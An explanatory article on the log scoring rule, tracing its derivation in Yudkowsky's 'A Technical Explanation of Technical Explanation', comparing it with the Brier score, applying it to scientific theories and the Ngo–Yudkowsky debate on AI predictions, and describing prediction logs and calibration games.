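# The log score in Yudkowsky's "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" and in rationalist forecasting practice

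## The 2005 essay and how it derives the log score

The log score, or logarithmic scoring rule, is a way to grade probability forecasts. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. Assigning 100% to that outcome earns a score of zero, the best possible, and any lower probability earns a negative score. The statistician I. J. Good described the rule in 1952. Many people who now score their own predictions with it, particularly on the discussion forum LessWrong, know it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2005 essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*.

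Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, wrote the essay for readers who already have a firm grasp of Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The essay is a sequel to an introduction to the theorem that required only arithmetic, and it adds logarithms and claims about science and rationality. Yudkowsky warns that not all Bayesian researchers agree with those claims.

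### The students and the metal plate

The essay opens with a fable in which a teacher turns around a metal plate next to a hot radiator before some physics students come in. The students touch the plate and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm, and the teacher asks them to write down why. Some guess at air currents and others at odd patterns of metal inside the plate, but nobody writes that the result looks impossible.

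Yudkowsky usually draws the moral that a person who can explain any story equally well has no knowledge. Here he complains more specifically that the students wrote down words and thought they were doing physics. If they had measured the heat at several points and times, and known the diffusion equation, they might have calculated that someone turned the plate two minutes and fifteen seconds earlier. Yudkowsky adds that as a child he believed sound and light were waves, and that he learned years later, from the wave equation, what a physicist means by "wave".

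Yudkowsky presents this as the difference between a verbal and a technical understanding, then immediately teases anyone who accepts it, because his explanation so far has itself been verbal. A technical explanation of the difference needs a number for how strongly an explanation predicted a result.

### Probability mass and honest bets

A forecaster predicts whether a light will flash red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. Probability mass is the total of 100% that the forecaster must divide among the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky compares it to a lump of clay, since putting more on blue leaves less for red or green. The forecaster cannot, for example, give red 75% and blue 80%.

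The essay then replaces the clay with a dollar of play money, which a player spreads over the three colours. An experimenter pays out real money based only on the amount bet on the winning colour. The obvious scheme is to pay that amount. Suppose red wins 60% of the time and blue and green 20% each. An honest player who bets 60, 20 and 20 cents collects 60 cents six times in ten and 20 cents four times in ten, an average of 44 cents. A player who puts the whole dollar on red averages 60 cents. Each cent moved from blue or green to red gains 0.6 of a cent on average and loses only 0.2, so the player does best by betting everything on red, and the experimenter never learns how likely the player thinks blue and green are.

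People do not always find this strategy. Yudkowsky cites a 1966 experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards, who showed subjects a random sequence of cards, 70% of them blue and 30% red, and paid them a nickel for each correct guess. Always guessing blue would have been right 70% of the time, but the subjects guessed blue on only about 76% of the cards.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score only if they state the probabilities they actually hold. Such a rule also favours the better-informed forecaster. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes on statistics, includes an exercise in which two people predict the same long sequence, and the one whose probability matches the true frequency gets the better score.

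### From two flashes to a logarithm

Many rules are proper, at least for a light with two colours, so Yudkowsky adds a second requirement. The total score must not depend on whether the experimenter treats two flashes as two predictions or as one.

Say a player gives green 60% on the first flash, and green comes up. The player then gives blue 25% on the second flash, and blue comes up. Before either flash, the same player would have given the sequence "green, then blue" a probability of 60% times 25%, or 15%. The requirement is that the score for 15% equal the score for 60% plus the score for 25%. In general, for any two probabilities x and y,

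Score(xy) = Score(x) + Score(y).

Setting x and y both to 1 in this equation shows that certainty in the truth must score 0. If we set the unit by giving a probability of 1/2 a score of −1, then 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, must score −2, and 1/8 must score −3. The square root of 1/2, about 71%, must score −1/2, since multiplying it by itself gives 1/2. The same reasoning determines the score for every fractional power of 1/2 and, if the score has no sudden jumps, for every probability in between. The result is Score(p) = log₂(p). Choosing a different unit multiplies every score by the same positive number.

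Yudkowsky presents the logarithm as the only possible answer. This is true provided that the score depends only on the winner's probability, as the rules of the betting game already require, and that it is continuous, which Yudkowsky takes for granted.

Nothing in the equation mentions honesty, so it remains to check that the log score is proper. Yudkowsky leaves this to readers with calculus. For two outcomes it takes a few lines. A forecaster believes the first outcome has probability p and reports q. The expected score, in natural logarithms, is

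p log(q) + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score peaks only at q = p. Someone who believes 60% and reports it expects a score of −0.97 bits (using log base 2). They would expect −1.00 if they reported 50% and −1.42 if they reported 90%.

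### Bits, decibels and the cost of zero

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. In base 2 the unit is the bit, which corresponds to a factor of two in probability. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the score in decibels, and ten decibels correspond to a factor of ten. One bit is about three decibels.

| Probability given to what happened | Bits | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.04 |
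| 90% | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −1 | −3 |
| 25% | −2 | −6 |
| 10% | −3.3 | −10 |
| 1% | −6.6 | −20 |
| 0.1% | −10 | −30 |
| 0% | −∞ | −∞ |

*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019), by the mathematician Randall McCutcheon, interprets the log score in bits as minus the amount the forecaster still had to learn. If a forecaster gives rain a 25% chance and it rains, the probability of rain rises fourfold to 100%, so the forecaster learns two bits. If it stays dry, the probability of dry weather rises from 75% to 100%, and the forecaster learns about 0.4 of a bit.

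Even an honest forecaster expects a negative score when the outcome is uncertain. For a light that flashes blue half the time and red and green a quarter each, the best possible average is −1.5 bits. Researchers who train language models often report perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log score, which falls as predictions improve. The lowest possible perplexity for this light is about 2.8. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for common limits on AI capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is excellent for research but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan also pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing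 code and solving science problems.

The bottom row of the table follows from the scale. Each halving of the probability lowers the score by another bit, without limit, so giving zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity. Scores add up, so no later success can offset an infinite loss. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke religion, "Bayesianity", in which the mathematician Laplace judges the dead by multiplying together the probabilities they gave to everything that happened to them. A believer who gives each sunrise 99.9% loses about 30% of the running product every year. Raising the figure to 99.999% leaves 77% of it after seventy years. Raising it to 100% avoids even that loss as long as the sun rises, but a single missed sunrise then reduces the product to zero, whereas at 99.999% it would lower the score by 50 decibels.

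Some scholars consider this severity a flaw in the rule. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that it makes calling an extremely improbable event impossible an unforgivable mistake. McCutcheon answers that a forecaster can easily avoid the mistake, since the penalty is only about 40 bits if an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance happens, and that someone who really held a probability of zero would keep taking losing bets forever. This is a good answer for forecasters who have thought about the number, but a weaker one for those who type 0% as shorthand for "very unlikely".

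### The squared-error rule

Before arriving at the logarithm, Yudkowsky gives another example of a proper rule, which pays a dollar minus the squared error of the bet on the winning colour. A player with 30 cents on the winner has an error of 0.7, which squares to 0.49, and so receives 51 cents. In an aside, he shows that the rule is proper for a light with two colours.

The light in the essay has three colours, and with three the rule no longer makes the honest bet the best one. If the true frequencies are 50% for red, 30% for blue and 20% for green, an honest bet earns 60.0 cents on average, while a bet of about 61, 35 and 3 cents earns 61.3. A reader on LessWrong noticed the problem, and the thread *Question on math in "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation"* gives the condition for the best bet. One minus the bet on a colour (in dollars), times that colour's frequency, must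 be equal for all three colours. For the honest bet the products are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, so the player gains by moving money from green to red.

The rule fails because it squares only the error on the winning colour. With two colours, any money not bet on the winner is on the loser, so one square accounts for both errors. With three, the player can divide that money between the two losing colours in any way without changing the score.

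Another reader in the thread fixed the problem by adding up the squared errors on all the colours, which is the rule the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. Let xᵢ be the probability stated for outcome i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The penalty is the sum of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all outcomes, and lower is better. If the forecast gives red 50% and the other two colours 30% and 20%, and red occurs, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The full rule is proper for any number of outcomes, because a colour with true frequency p and stated probability x contributes (x − p)² + p(1 − p) on average, which is smallest when x equals p. On yes-or-no questions the two squared errors are always equal, so forecasters usually count only one of them. By "Brier score" they generally mean the average of that error over their questions.

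### Why three outcomes leave only the logarithm

The failure with three colours is an instance of a general theorem. Take any rule that looks only at the probability p on the winner, and suppose that with three or more possible outcomes no forecaster ever expects to gain by misreporting. Then, as Aczel and Ostrowski prove in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, the score must be a log(p) + b, where b is any constant and a is not negative. (If a is zero, everyone gets the same payment whatever they say.)

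For a smooth rule f, the proof compares an honest report with one that moves a small amount of probability from red to blue. Per unit of probability moved, the expected gain is blue's probability times the slope of f at that probability, and the expected loss is the same product for red. If honesty is best, the two must be equal, so p times the slope of f at p has the same value for both colours. With a third colour to take the remaining probability, red and blue can have almost any pair of values, so the product must be constant, and only a logarithm has a slope proportional to 1/p. With two colours, the probabilities are always p and 1 − p, so the product only has to be symmetrical about one half, which is true for many functions. Aczel and Ostrowski give the example 2p − p², which is Yudkowsky's squared-error rule multiplied out.

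The theorem first appeared in 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy announced it without proof, credited it to the mathematician Andrew Gleason, and left out the restriction to three or more outcomes. McCarthy had been working out how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his real probabilities. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had pointed out an error in the case of two possible weathers, but said he had lost interest and never understood exactly what the issue was. McCutcheon credits the proof for differentiable rules to *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966). Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted to mark students on the probabilities they gave to test answers. P. Fischer removed the need for differentiability in 1972.

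In Yudkowsky's essay, the squared-error rule passes the test of honesty and is rejected only because it breaks the invariance between separate and joint scoring. But with a three-coloured light and an experimenter who ignores the losing bets, the rule fails the test of honesty too. Honesty alone then requires a logarithmic score, and the invariance adds only that b must be zero. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore more secure than his argument for it, provided one accepts that the losing bets should not count.

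The full Brier rule does count the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen, and McCutcheon gives an example of how this can affect scores. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but they disagree about the die. Amy gives "tails, then a six" 10% and "tails, then another number" 20%, while Beatrice gives each 15%. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Their log scores are equal. The philosopher James Joyce has defended a principle that supports the Brier ranking, that a forecast halfway between two equally inaccurate ones should always count as more accurate than either, though he later treated it as optional. McCutcheon replies that shifting probability between two outcomes that did not happen brings nobody closer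 to the truth. That seems right when the only question is how strongly a forecaster expected what occurred.

The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, so the case for the logarithm there rests on the invariance. McCutcheon illustrates the invariance with two forecasters predicting rain in New York and Tokyo. The first gives 1/2 for each city, the second gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo, and both treat the cities as independent. It rains in both. The second forecaster has the better (lower) Brier total when the cities are scored separately, 0.48 against 0.50, but the first has the better score when the four possible combinations are scored as a single question, 0.75 against 0.84. The log score gives the first forecaster −2 bits and the second −1.9 either way. This matters a good deal for comparing theories, because the theories don't determine how the data are grouped. But someone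 who scores a fixed list of yes-or-no questions one at a time never regroups them, so the invariance gives them only a weak reason to prefer the log score.

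## Scoring a theory by what it predicted

The log score can rate both people and theories, if each theory gives every possible result a probability. In the main example of Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the result is a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts at the supermarket.

### Four theories of one number

The precise theory gives 51 a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 99 numbers, about 0.1% each. The vague theory gives 90% to the numbers from 50 to 59, or 9% each. The ignorant theory gives every number 1%. The theory Yudkowsky calls stupid gives 90% to the numbers from 0 to 9, which leaves about 0.1% for each of the others.

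If the price ends in 51, the precise and vague theories have both made a correct prediction with 90% confidence. But the vague theory spreads its 90% over ten numbers, so it scores 10 decibels lower. To match the precise theory's score whichever number in the fifties came up, it would need a total probability of 900%. The stupid theory scores worse than ignorance would.

Suppose instead that three visits to the supermarket give 52, 51 and 58. The precise theory loses about 30 decibels on each of its two misses. All figures below are in decibels.

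| Theory | Score for a single 51 | Score for 52, 51, 58 | Prior | Three results plus prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | −0.5 | −60 | −23 | −83 |
| Vague | −10.5 | −31 | −13 | −44 |
| Ignorant | −20 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Stupid | −29.5 | −89 | −13 | −102 |

Yudkowsky rounds to powers of ten and gets −60, −30, −60 and −90 for the three results.

The prior column shows how probable each theory was, relative to the ignorant theory, before anyone looked at a price. Yudkowsky gives a 50% chance that the price moves over the whole range, 25% that it stays within one band of ten, and 25% that it never changes. Split evenly, that is 2.5% for each of the ten possible bands and 0.25% for each of the hundred possible fixed prices. The prior odds are therefore 1:10:200 for the precise, vague and ignorant theories. The stupid theory also predicts a single band, so its prior is also 10 on this scale.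 With the priors added, the vague theory beats the ignorant theory by 16 decibels, or odds of about 36 to 1.

The vague theory would have won those three rounds even without the priors. After a single 51, though, the priors change the result. The precise theory has the best score, but the ignorant theory is still the most probable, at just over 50%, with the precise and vague theories at about 24% each. A second 51 raises the precise theory's probability to 89%.

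### From scores to odds

Adding the prior to the score is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The likelihood ratio is the probability one hypothesis gave to the observed result, divided by the probability another gave it. For theories A and B and data D,

log P(D|A) − log P(D|B) = log [P(D|A) / P(D|B)],

so the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. In logarithms, the new odds are the prior odds plus the difference in scores. A lead of 10 decibels turns even odds into 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

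A low score is evidence against a theory only if some rival scores higher. Someone who believes a coin is fair gives each particular sequence of twenty tosses a probability of about one in a million. They will score about −60 decibels whichever sequence comes up, so the low score alone gives them no reason to give up their belief.

It's always possible to invent a rival theory with a higher score. Say a coin lands HHTTHTTTTH. The theory that someone fixed the coin to produce exactly this sequence gives it a probability of 100%, while the fair-coin theory gives it 1 in 1,024, so the fixed-coin theory leads by 30 decibels. Suppose you began with a 1% suspicion that the coin was fixed. That 1% had to cover all 1,024 ways of fixing ten tosses, so this particular fix started at about one in 100,000. Its low prior cancels its lead, and the chance that the coin is fixed stays at 1%. Adding the 30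 decibels to the whole 1% would wrongly give odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of a fix. If the next ten tosses repeat the sequence, the same theory gains another 30 decibels, and the odds do rise to about 10 to 1.

Without priors, a theory written afterwards to match the data would always win, which statisticians call overfitting. The log score doesn't supply the priors, so two people can agree on every score and still disagree about which theory is probably true, at least until one theory's lead in score exceeds the difference between their priors.

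### Fit, phlogiston and emergence

Yudkowsky concludes that a technical explanation concentrates probability on particular results in advance, while a verbal explanation relies on a feeling that it fits the event. Any number of results can each seem to fit, but their probabilities have to add up to 100%. He imagines a numerologist who finds it almost inevitable that last week's winning lottery ball, out of 52, was the lucky number 7. Asked about next week, the numerologist can't give both 7 and 11 a 90% chance, even if both are considered lucky.

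Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by saying that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. They said a flame in a closed container went out because the air had become saturated with phlogiston. According to Yudkowsky, they gave this explanation only after watching the flame go out, and they could never use the theory to rule out any outcome. He therefore counts it as a disguised form of the ignorant theory.

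He makes the same complaint about people who say that intelligence is an "emergent phenomenon" and explain no further. His test is to delete the word "emergent" and see whether the sentence has lost anything. He doesn't object to a model of how the behaviour of individual ants produces that of the colony, because such a model makes predictions whether or not anyone calls the result emergent.

### Darwin against Kelvin

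Natural selection in Darwin's day would have failed a strict version of this standard. It made no quantitative predictions, nobody knew about DNA, and Darwin had mostly explained things that naturalists had already seen. It also conflicted with the physics of the time. Evolution seemed to need hundreds of millions of years or more, while physicists calculated that gravitational energy could have kept the Sun burning for only about 40 million. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, thought such limits ruled out natural selection as the way species had changed. But the physicists did not know about nuclear reactions, and Darwin's theory turned out to be right.

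*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* calls a theory like Darwin's "semitechnical". Such a theory can't give exact figures, but it can still score much better than its rivals over many predictions. Suppose a theory answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. It gains an average of about 0.28 of a bit per question over a coin flip. After a hundred independent questions, the likelihood ratio favors the theory over the coin flip by more than 200 million to one.

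Kelvin's estimate shows that a precise calculation doesn't justify an equally precise forecast. His figure of 40 million years depended on physicists knowing every source of the Sun's heat. Someone who had assigned a 5% probability to an unknown source would have lost only 13 decibels when the Sun turned out to be older.

Still, Yudkowsky admits he chose this case with hindsight, and plenty of vague theories that contradicted physics were wrong. He also points out that semitechnical theories are easy to misuse. As late as the 1960s, some biologists wrote that animals limited their breeding for the good of the species, though the best evolutionary theorists knew this was a mistake.

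Darwin's theory also raises the question of whether evidence counts if it came before the theory, and Yudkowsky says it does. The probability a theory assigns to a result doesn't depend on when someone calculates it. He therefore regards the demand for advance prediction as a custom of science that exists because people who already know the answer tend to adjust what their theory "predicted". He notes that astronomers accepted Newton's theory of gravity long before Neptune was discovered in 1846, which he takes to be the theory's first successful advance prediction. He overlooks the return of Halley's comet in 1758, but even that came some seventy years after Newton published.

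### Who assigns the probabilities?

Unlike the walnut theories, theories stated in words don't come with probabilities. Yudkowsky suggests that a vast enough intelligence could work out how well a verbal theory's supporters would think each possible result fitted the theory, then scale those judgements to add up to 100%. This defines a score for a vague theory but doesn't give people a way to calculate it.

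In practice a person has to choose the numbers. In the forum post *Against strong bayesianism*, a Bayesian character in a dialogue concedes that humans can't use complete descriptions of the universe as their hypotheses. They have to assign rough probabilities to incomplete ones. Two people can complete the same hypothesis differently and so give it different scores.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo went further in his post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, which objects to the idea that people should ideally reason by assigning degrees of belief to propositions. In the comments, a defender of Bayesianism argued that vague words merely have fuzzy boundaries, which a Bayesian can model as statistical clusters. Another commenter replied that language depends so heavily on context that no rewording removes all the vagueness. For scoring, the defender's answer works where people can agree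 beforehand on what would count as each outcome. They can easily do so for a price, but for "evolution needs a very long time" someone would first have to name a number of years.

Yudkowsky advises asking a theory's best advocates what it predicts, writing the answer down before the result is known, and letting the theory's critics cross-examine those advocates. He learned the need for this when a friend argued that changes in the fossil record were too sudden for standard evolutionary theory. Yudkowsky began to defend the theory, then realised that he could not have said in advance whether it predicted smooth or jagged change. His friend couldn't have said either. A critic who decides afterwards what a theory should have predicted makes the same mistake as an advocate who does.

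### Does predicting well amount to explaining?

Yudkowsky treats explaining and anticipating as the same thing. He asks readers how they would explain waking up with a blue tentacle in place of an arm. Aliens or hallucinations would "fit", but he says a good explanation would have made a person worry about it the night before.

This seems too strong, since people can predict a storm accurately from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. A defender of the log score can reply that the scoring should cover more experiments. If someone lowers the needle by hand, a theory that falling barometers cause storms will predict a storm and score very badly when none comes. That answers the example, but only by adding tests in which people intervene. A good score on passive observations alone doesn't show that a theory has found the cause.

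Yudkowsky argues that the most accurate model of a Boeing 747 we have the computing power to run might slightly violate conservation of momentum, but that this wouldn't mean the aircraft does. In his view, the best theory is the one that best predicts all the experiments together, including those that examine the wing atom by atom.

*Solutions to problems with Bayesianism*, another forum dialogue, raises a difficulty about theories that are known to be false. Newton's mechanics is false, so its probability is zero, and no number of correct predictions can raise it. Yet physicists who relied on it were surely more reasonable than people who believed in fairies. The log score helps because it rates the probabilities a theory gives to results, regardless of how likely the theory is to be exactly true. Newton's theory still needs a margin of error. It predicted that the orientation of Mercury's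 orbit would shift by 5,557 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers measured 5,600. With no margin, that one result would score minus infinity. With a reasonable margin, the Mercury result lowers the theory's score slightly, and the theory still scores far better than belief in fairies.

### Ngo asks for advance predictions

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated, in a long text conversation, whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence met this kind of standard. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to act roughly as expected utility theory describes, choosing actions by how much it values the possible outcomes and how likely each action is to produce them. This is part of his case that such an AI would be extremely dangerous. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made.

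Yudkowsky said the theory had few famous predictions because people had already noticed most of what it predicts, such as that people want some things more than others, or that they look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which gets no credit for predicting that people will enjoy sex because everybody already knew that. Ngo replied that any theory can be made to match familiar facts, and that people easily overestimate how strongly such facts support an elegant theory. He said the best protection science has found against this is to make predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky answered that some theories account for the past better than others, if people derive the predictions validly. He said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that refusing to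 reason from them would mean relying on some other theory without saying so. He added that he was less confident than he would be about a law of physics.

The 2005 essay offers support for both positions. It allows old evidence to count but warns that people cheat when they use it. Under the log score, a correct prediction helps a theory only against rivals that gave the result a lower probability. Yudkowsky's examples of human behaviour count heavily against a theory that people act at random, but Ngo didn't hold such a theory. He doubted that expected utility was a reliable guide to future AI, and someone with that doubt also expects people to look for ways around regulations. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the examples favour neither side. In a summary below the transcript, which neither man endorsed, a reader similarly describes Ngo as worried that when predictions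 are this obvious, it is hard to tell how much they favour the theory over its rivals.

Ngo later explained that he wanted advance predictions mainly to tell a well-defined theory from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that expected utility is more like calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity, so the right question is whether a particular system fits it. This distinction is fair, but it means he has to support the empirical claim that future AI systems will fit. One reader did offer a testable prediction about bacteria. The reader said it should be possible to assign each chemical in a cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones, but knew of no experiments that had checked this.

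In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind" and added that his model didn't imply he should be able to make them. He gave some credit to the AI researcher Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, for something like an advance prediction of what the language model GPT-3 could do, and counted it as some evidence for Amodei's view over his own.

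Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) continue the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title promises. They write for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. To put their charge of unfalsifiability in log-score terms, one has to name a rival theory. If Yudkowsky's theory and a more optimistic one give the same probabilities to everything that happens before a catastrophe, events up to that point can't favour either theory. To separate the two by score, someone has to find a nearer event on which they disagree and get both sides to state a probability before it happens.

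## Scoring your own predictions: prediction logs and calibration games

A person can apply the log score to their own forecasts by keeping a prediction log. They write a question whose answer they can check later, state a probability, record what happens and calculate the score. Once they have enough results, they look for a pattern in their mistakes.

### Keeping a prediction log

Writing a testable question is hard. The writer Gwern Branwen has logged well over a thousand predictions, and reports in *Prediction Markets* that most of his beliefs turned out to be too vague to test. He advises wording a question so that even a hostile and suspicious reader would have to agree on the answer. "The globe will warm by 1°F" fails this test because it gives no deadline or source for the measurement. Branwen's replacement specifies a rise of at least 1°F in average global temperatures according to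 the next report of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, but it still needs a starting year.

To choose a probability, Branwen begins with how often similar things have happened. One of his examples is a prediction that a nuclear accident of the highest severity would happen by the end of 2020. Chernobyl and Fukushima were the only two such accidents in more than forty years, which suggests about 40% for the nine years the prediction covered, before any adjustment for safer or older reactors. Soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011, 50% or 60% might have felt right. No such accident happened, so a forecaster who said 40% gave 60% to the actual outcome and scores −0.74 bits, while one who said 60% scores −1.32.

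He also asks what a prediction implies about the present. In 2011 he gave a 3% chance that someone would have lived to 130 by 2025, then realised that this person would already have to be 116, when the oldest living person was 115. Another check is to split a prediction into the steps it requires. One PredictionBook user gave an 80% chance to a story in which Barack Obama won re-election, Hillary Clinton brokered a two-state peace in the Middle East, and she then became president. Branwen counts six conditions in it. Even if each had an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story would have only a 26% chance.

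PredictionBook is a website for recording such forecasts. Yudkowsky (2009) announced it to LessWrong's readers in *Track your calibration*. He expected it to be hard to think of good short-term predictions and to carry on when the results were discouraging. He hoped people would use the site to challenge each other whenever they disagreed about a probability.

Few did so for long. Branwen joined in July 2010 and became the site's main user. At one count he had entered over 1,628 of its roughly 4,258 predictions, and 383 of his had been settled. He found that he was at first overconfident when he said 95% or more and underconfident between 60% and 90%. He was also too optimistic, especially about how soon people would finish things. The log made it harder for him to pretend he had known something all along. For example, he had given only a 5% chance to the 2011 downgrade of the United States'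 credit rating, so he noticed when pundits began treating it as unsurprising. He calls these lessons subjective impressions and says the practice took a lot of time.

### The Credence Calibration Game

Trivia answers can be checked at once, while a real forecast can take years to settle. In spring 2012 Andrew Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made a trivia game for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Critch describes it in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*. Players choose between two possible answers to a question, such as which of two very rich people is richer, and state a probability from 50% to 99% that they are right. The questions come from lists of facts, so that players think about what they know rather than whether someone is trying to trick them.

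If p is the probability the player gave to the correct answer, the score is

100 × log₂(2p).

This is the log score in hundredths of a bit, with a baseline of 50%. A player who says 80% and is right has assigned the truth 1.6 times the baseline probability. Since log₂(1.6) is 0.68, they earn 68 points. If they are wrong, they assigned the truth only 20%, so they lose 132 points. The last row of the table gives the average for a player who is right 70% of the time.

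| Stated probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | +26 | +49 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average if right 70% of the time | 0 | +9 | +12 | +8 | −10 | −100 |

Because the scoring rule is proper, the player does best by saying 70%. Being ten percentage points off in either direction lowers the expected score only slightly, but claiming 99% lowers it drastically.

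Critch considered a squared-error version, which is also proper, but rejected it partly because it would do too little to discourage a claim of 99.999%. One player objected that the penalty under any proper rule is exactly large enough to make honesty the best policy. Both have a point, because honest reports get the best average score under every proper rule, but the rules differ in how many points a player loses by misreporting. Someone who is 99% sure and says 99.999% loses an average of about 8.5 points per question on the game's scale, which has a maximum gain of about 100. They lose about one point on Critch's squared-error scale, which has a maximum gain of 2,500.

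### Ten questions under two rules

Suppose four players each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first knows nothing and says 50% every time. The other three pick the same answers and get eight right, but one gives every answer 80%, another 90% and the third 99%.

| Stated probability | Log score (bits) | Game points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −7.2 | +278 | 0.16 |
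| 90% | −7.9 | +214 | 0.17 |
| 99% | −13.4 | −340 | 0.196 |

The 80% player ranks first and the 90% player second under both rules. The player who says 99% beats the ignorant player on the Brier score but loses to them on the log score. Someone who always says 99% has to be right about 75% of the time to match the ignorant player's Brier score, and about 85% of the time to match their log score.

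*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* uses the example of a player who states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets two wrong to separate calibration from discrimination. A player who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers they call 50% likely are correct, but has no discrimination, since they give true and false answers the same probability. The 90% player is overconfident, yet gave the ten correct answers a joint probability of about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for the 50% player.

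The log score combines the two qualities, but they are easy to separate in this example. Knowing enough to get eight answers right improves the score by 2.8 bits, the gap between the 50% and 80% players. Compared with the 80% player, overconfidence worsens the 90% player's score by 0.6 bits and the 99% player's by 6.2 bits.

A listener can correct for a speaker's poor calibration. If someone who says "a million to one" is right nine times in ten, the listener can interpret it as "nine to one". But the listener still can't tell which answers are wrong, so a game shouldn't reward calibration alone. An early player of the Credence Calibration Game admitted to choosing percentages to even out the game's bar chart instead of to earn the most points.

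### A single number for overconfidence

*Crystal Ball Cup*, a 2025 forecasting contest, automates this translation. After the questions close, the organiser replaces each stated probability p with

pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

and looks for the value of c that would have given the contestant the best log score. The formula raises the odds to the power c, or in other words multiplies the log-odds by c. The contestant's confidence factor is 1/c, so a factor above 1 means overconfidence and a factor below 1 means underconfidence.

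The player who said 90% stated odds of 9 to 1 but was right at a rate of 4 to 1. Since 9 to the power 0.63 is 4, the best c is 0.63 and the factor is 1.6. The factor is 3.3 for the player who said 99% and 1 for the player who said 80%. The ignorant player has no factor, because even odds raised to any power c stay even.

Branwen was overconfident at the top of the range and underconfident in the middle, and these errors could cancel and leave a factor near 1 that hides them. The formula also leaves 50% unchanged, so it can miss a general lean towards "yes", such as a habit of expecting projects to finish on time. Plotting how often events happened at each stated probability would show both problems.

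### How a record can mislead

Such a plot needs many predictions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions at 90% will get at least two wrong about 26% of the time, so the 90% player's two errors above are only weak evidence of overconfidence. The same two errors are strong evidence that the 99% player is overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster would get at least two of ten wrong at 99% only about 0.4% of the time.

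Related questions make a record look like more evidence than it is. Branwen logged over 207 predictions about unreleased instalments of the Japanese series *Evangelion*, and one wrong idea about the plot could make dozens of them wrong. Suppose five questions all depend on the same event and a forecaster gives each 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the five scores add up to −16.6 bits. But the forecaster gave a 10% chance to all five failing together, which would score −3.3 as a single prediction. Honest probabilities still give the best score on average, but the total varies far more, and the calibration chart shows five misses where there was one. It is better to keep one question from each such group, or to state the later probabilities conditionally on the earlier answers.

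Rounding can ruin a log score. PredictionBook accepted only whole percentages, so users took 100% to mean anything above 99.5%. If someone who believes 99.6% enters 100% and is wrong, the entry taken literally scores minus infinity, while 99.6% would have scored about −8 bits. Scorers can avoid this by deciding beforehand to read 100% as, say, 99.5%.

Raw log scores are never positive, so answering another question can never raise the total. Someone who answers one question at 50% totals −1 bit, which beats the −7.2 bits of the skilled 80% player above. The Final Judgment in Yudkowsky's joke religion of Bayesianity has the same flaw, so dying young is the surest way to score well there.

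Subtracting the score of a 50% forecast fixes this, because a question the player skips and a question they know nothing about then both count as zero. But forecasters can then raise their total by answering easy questions, for example gaining nearly one bit a day by predicting that the sun will rise. Totals are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

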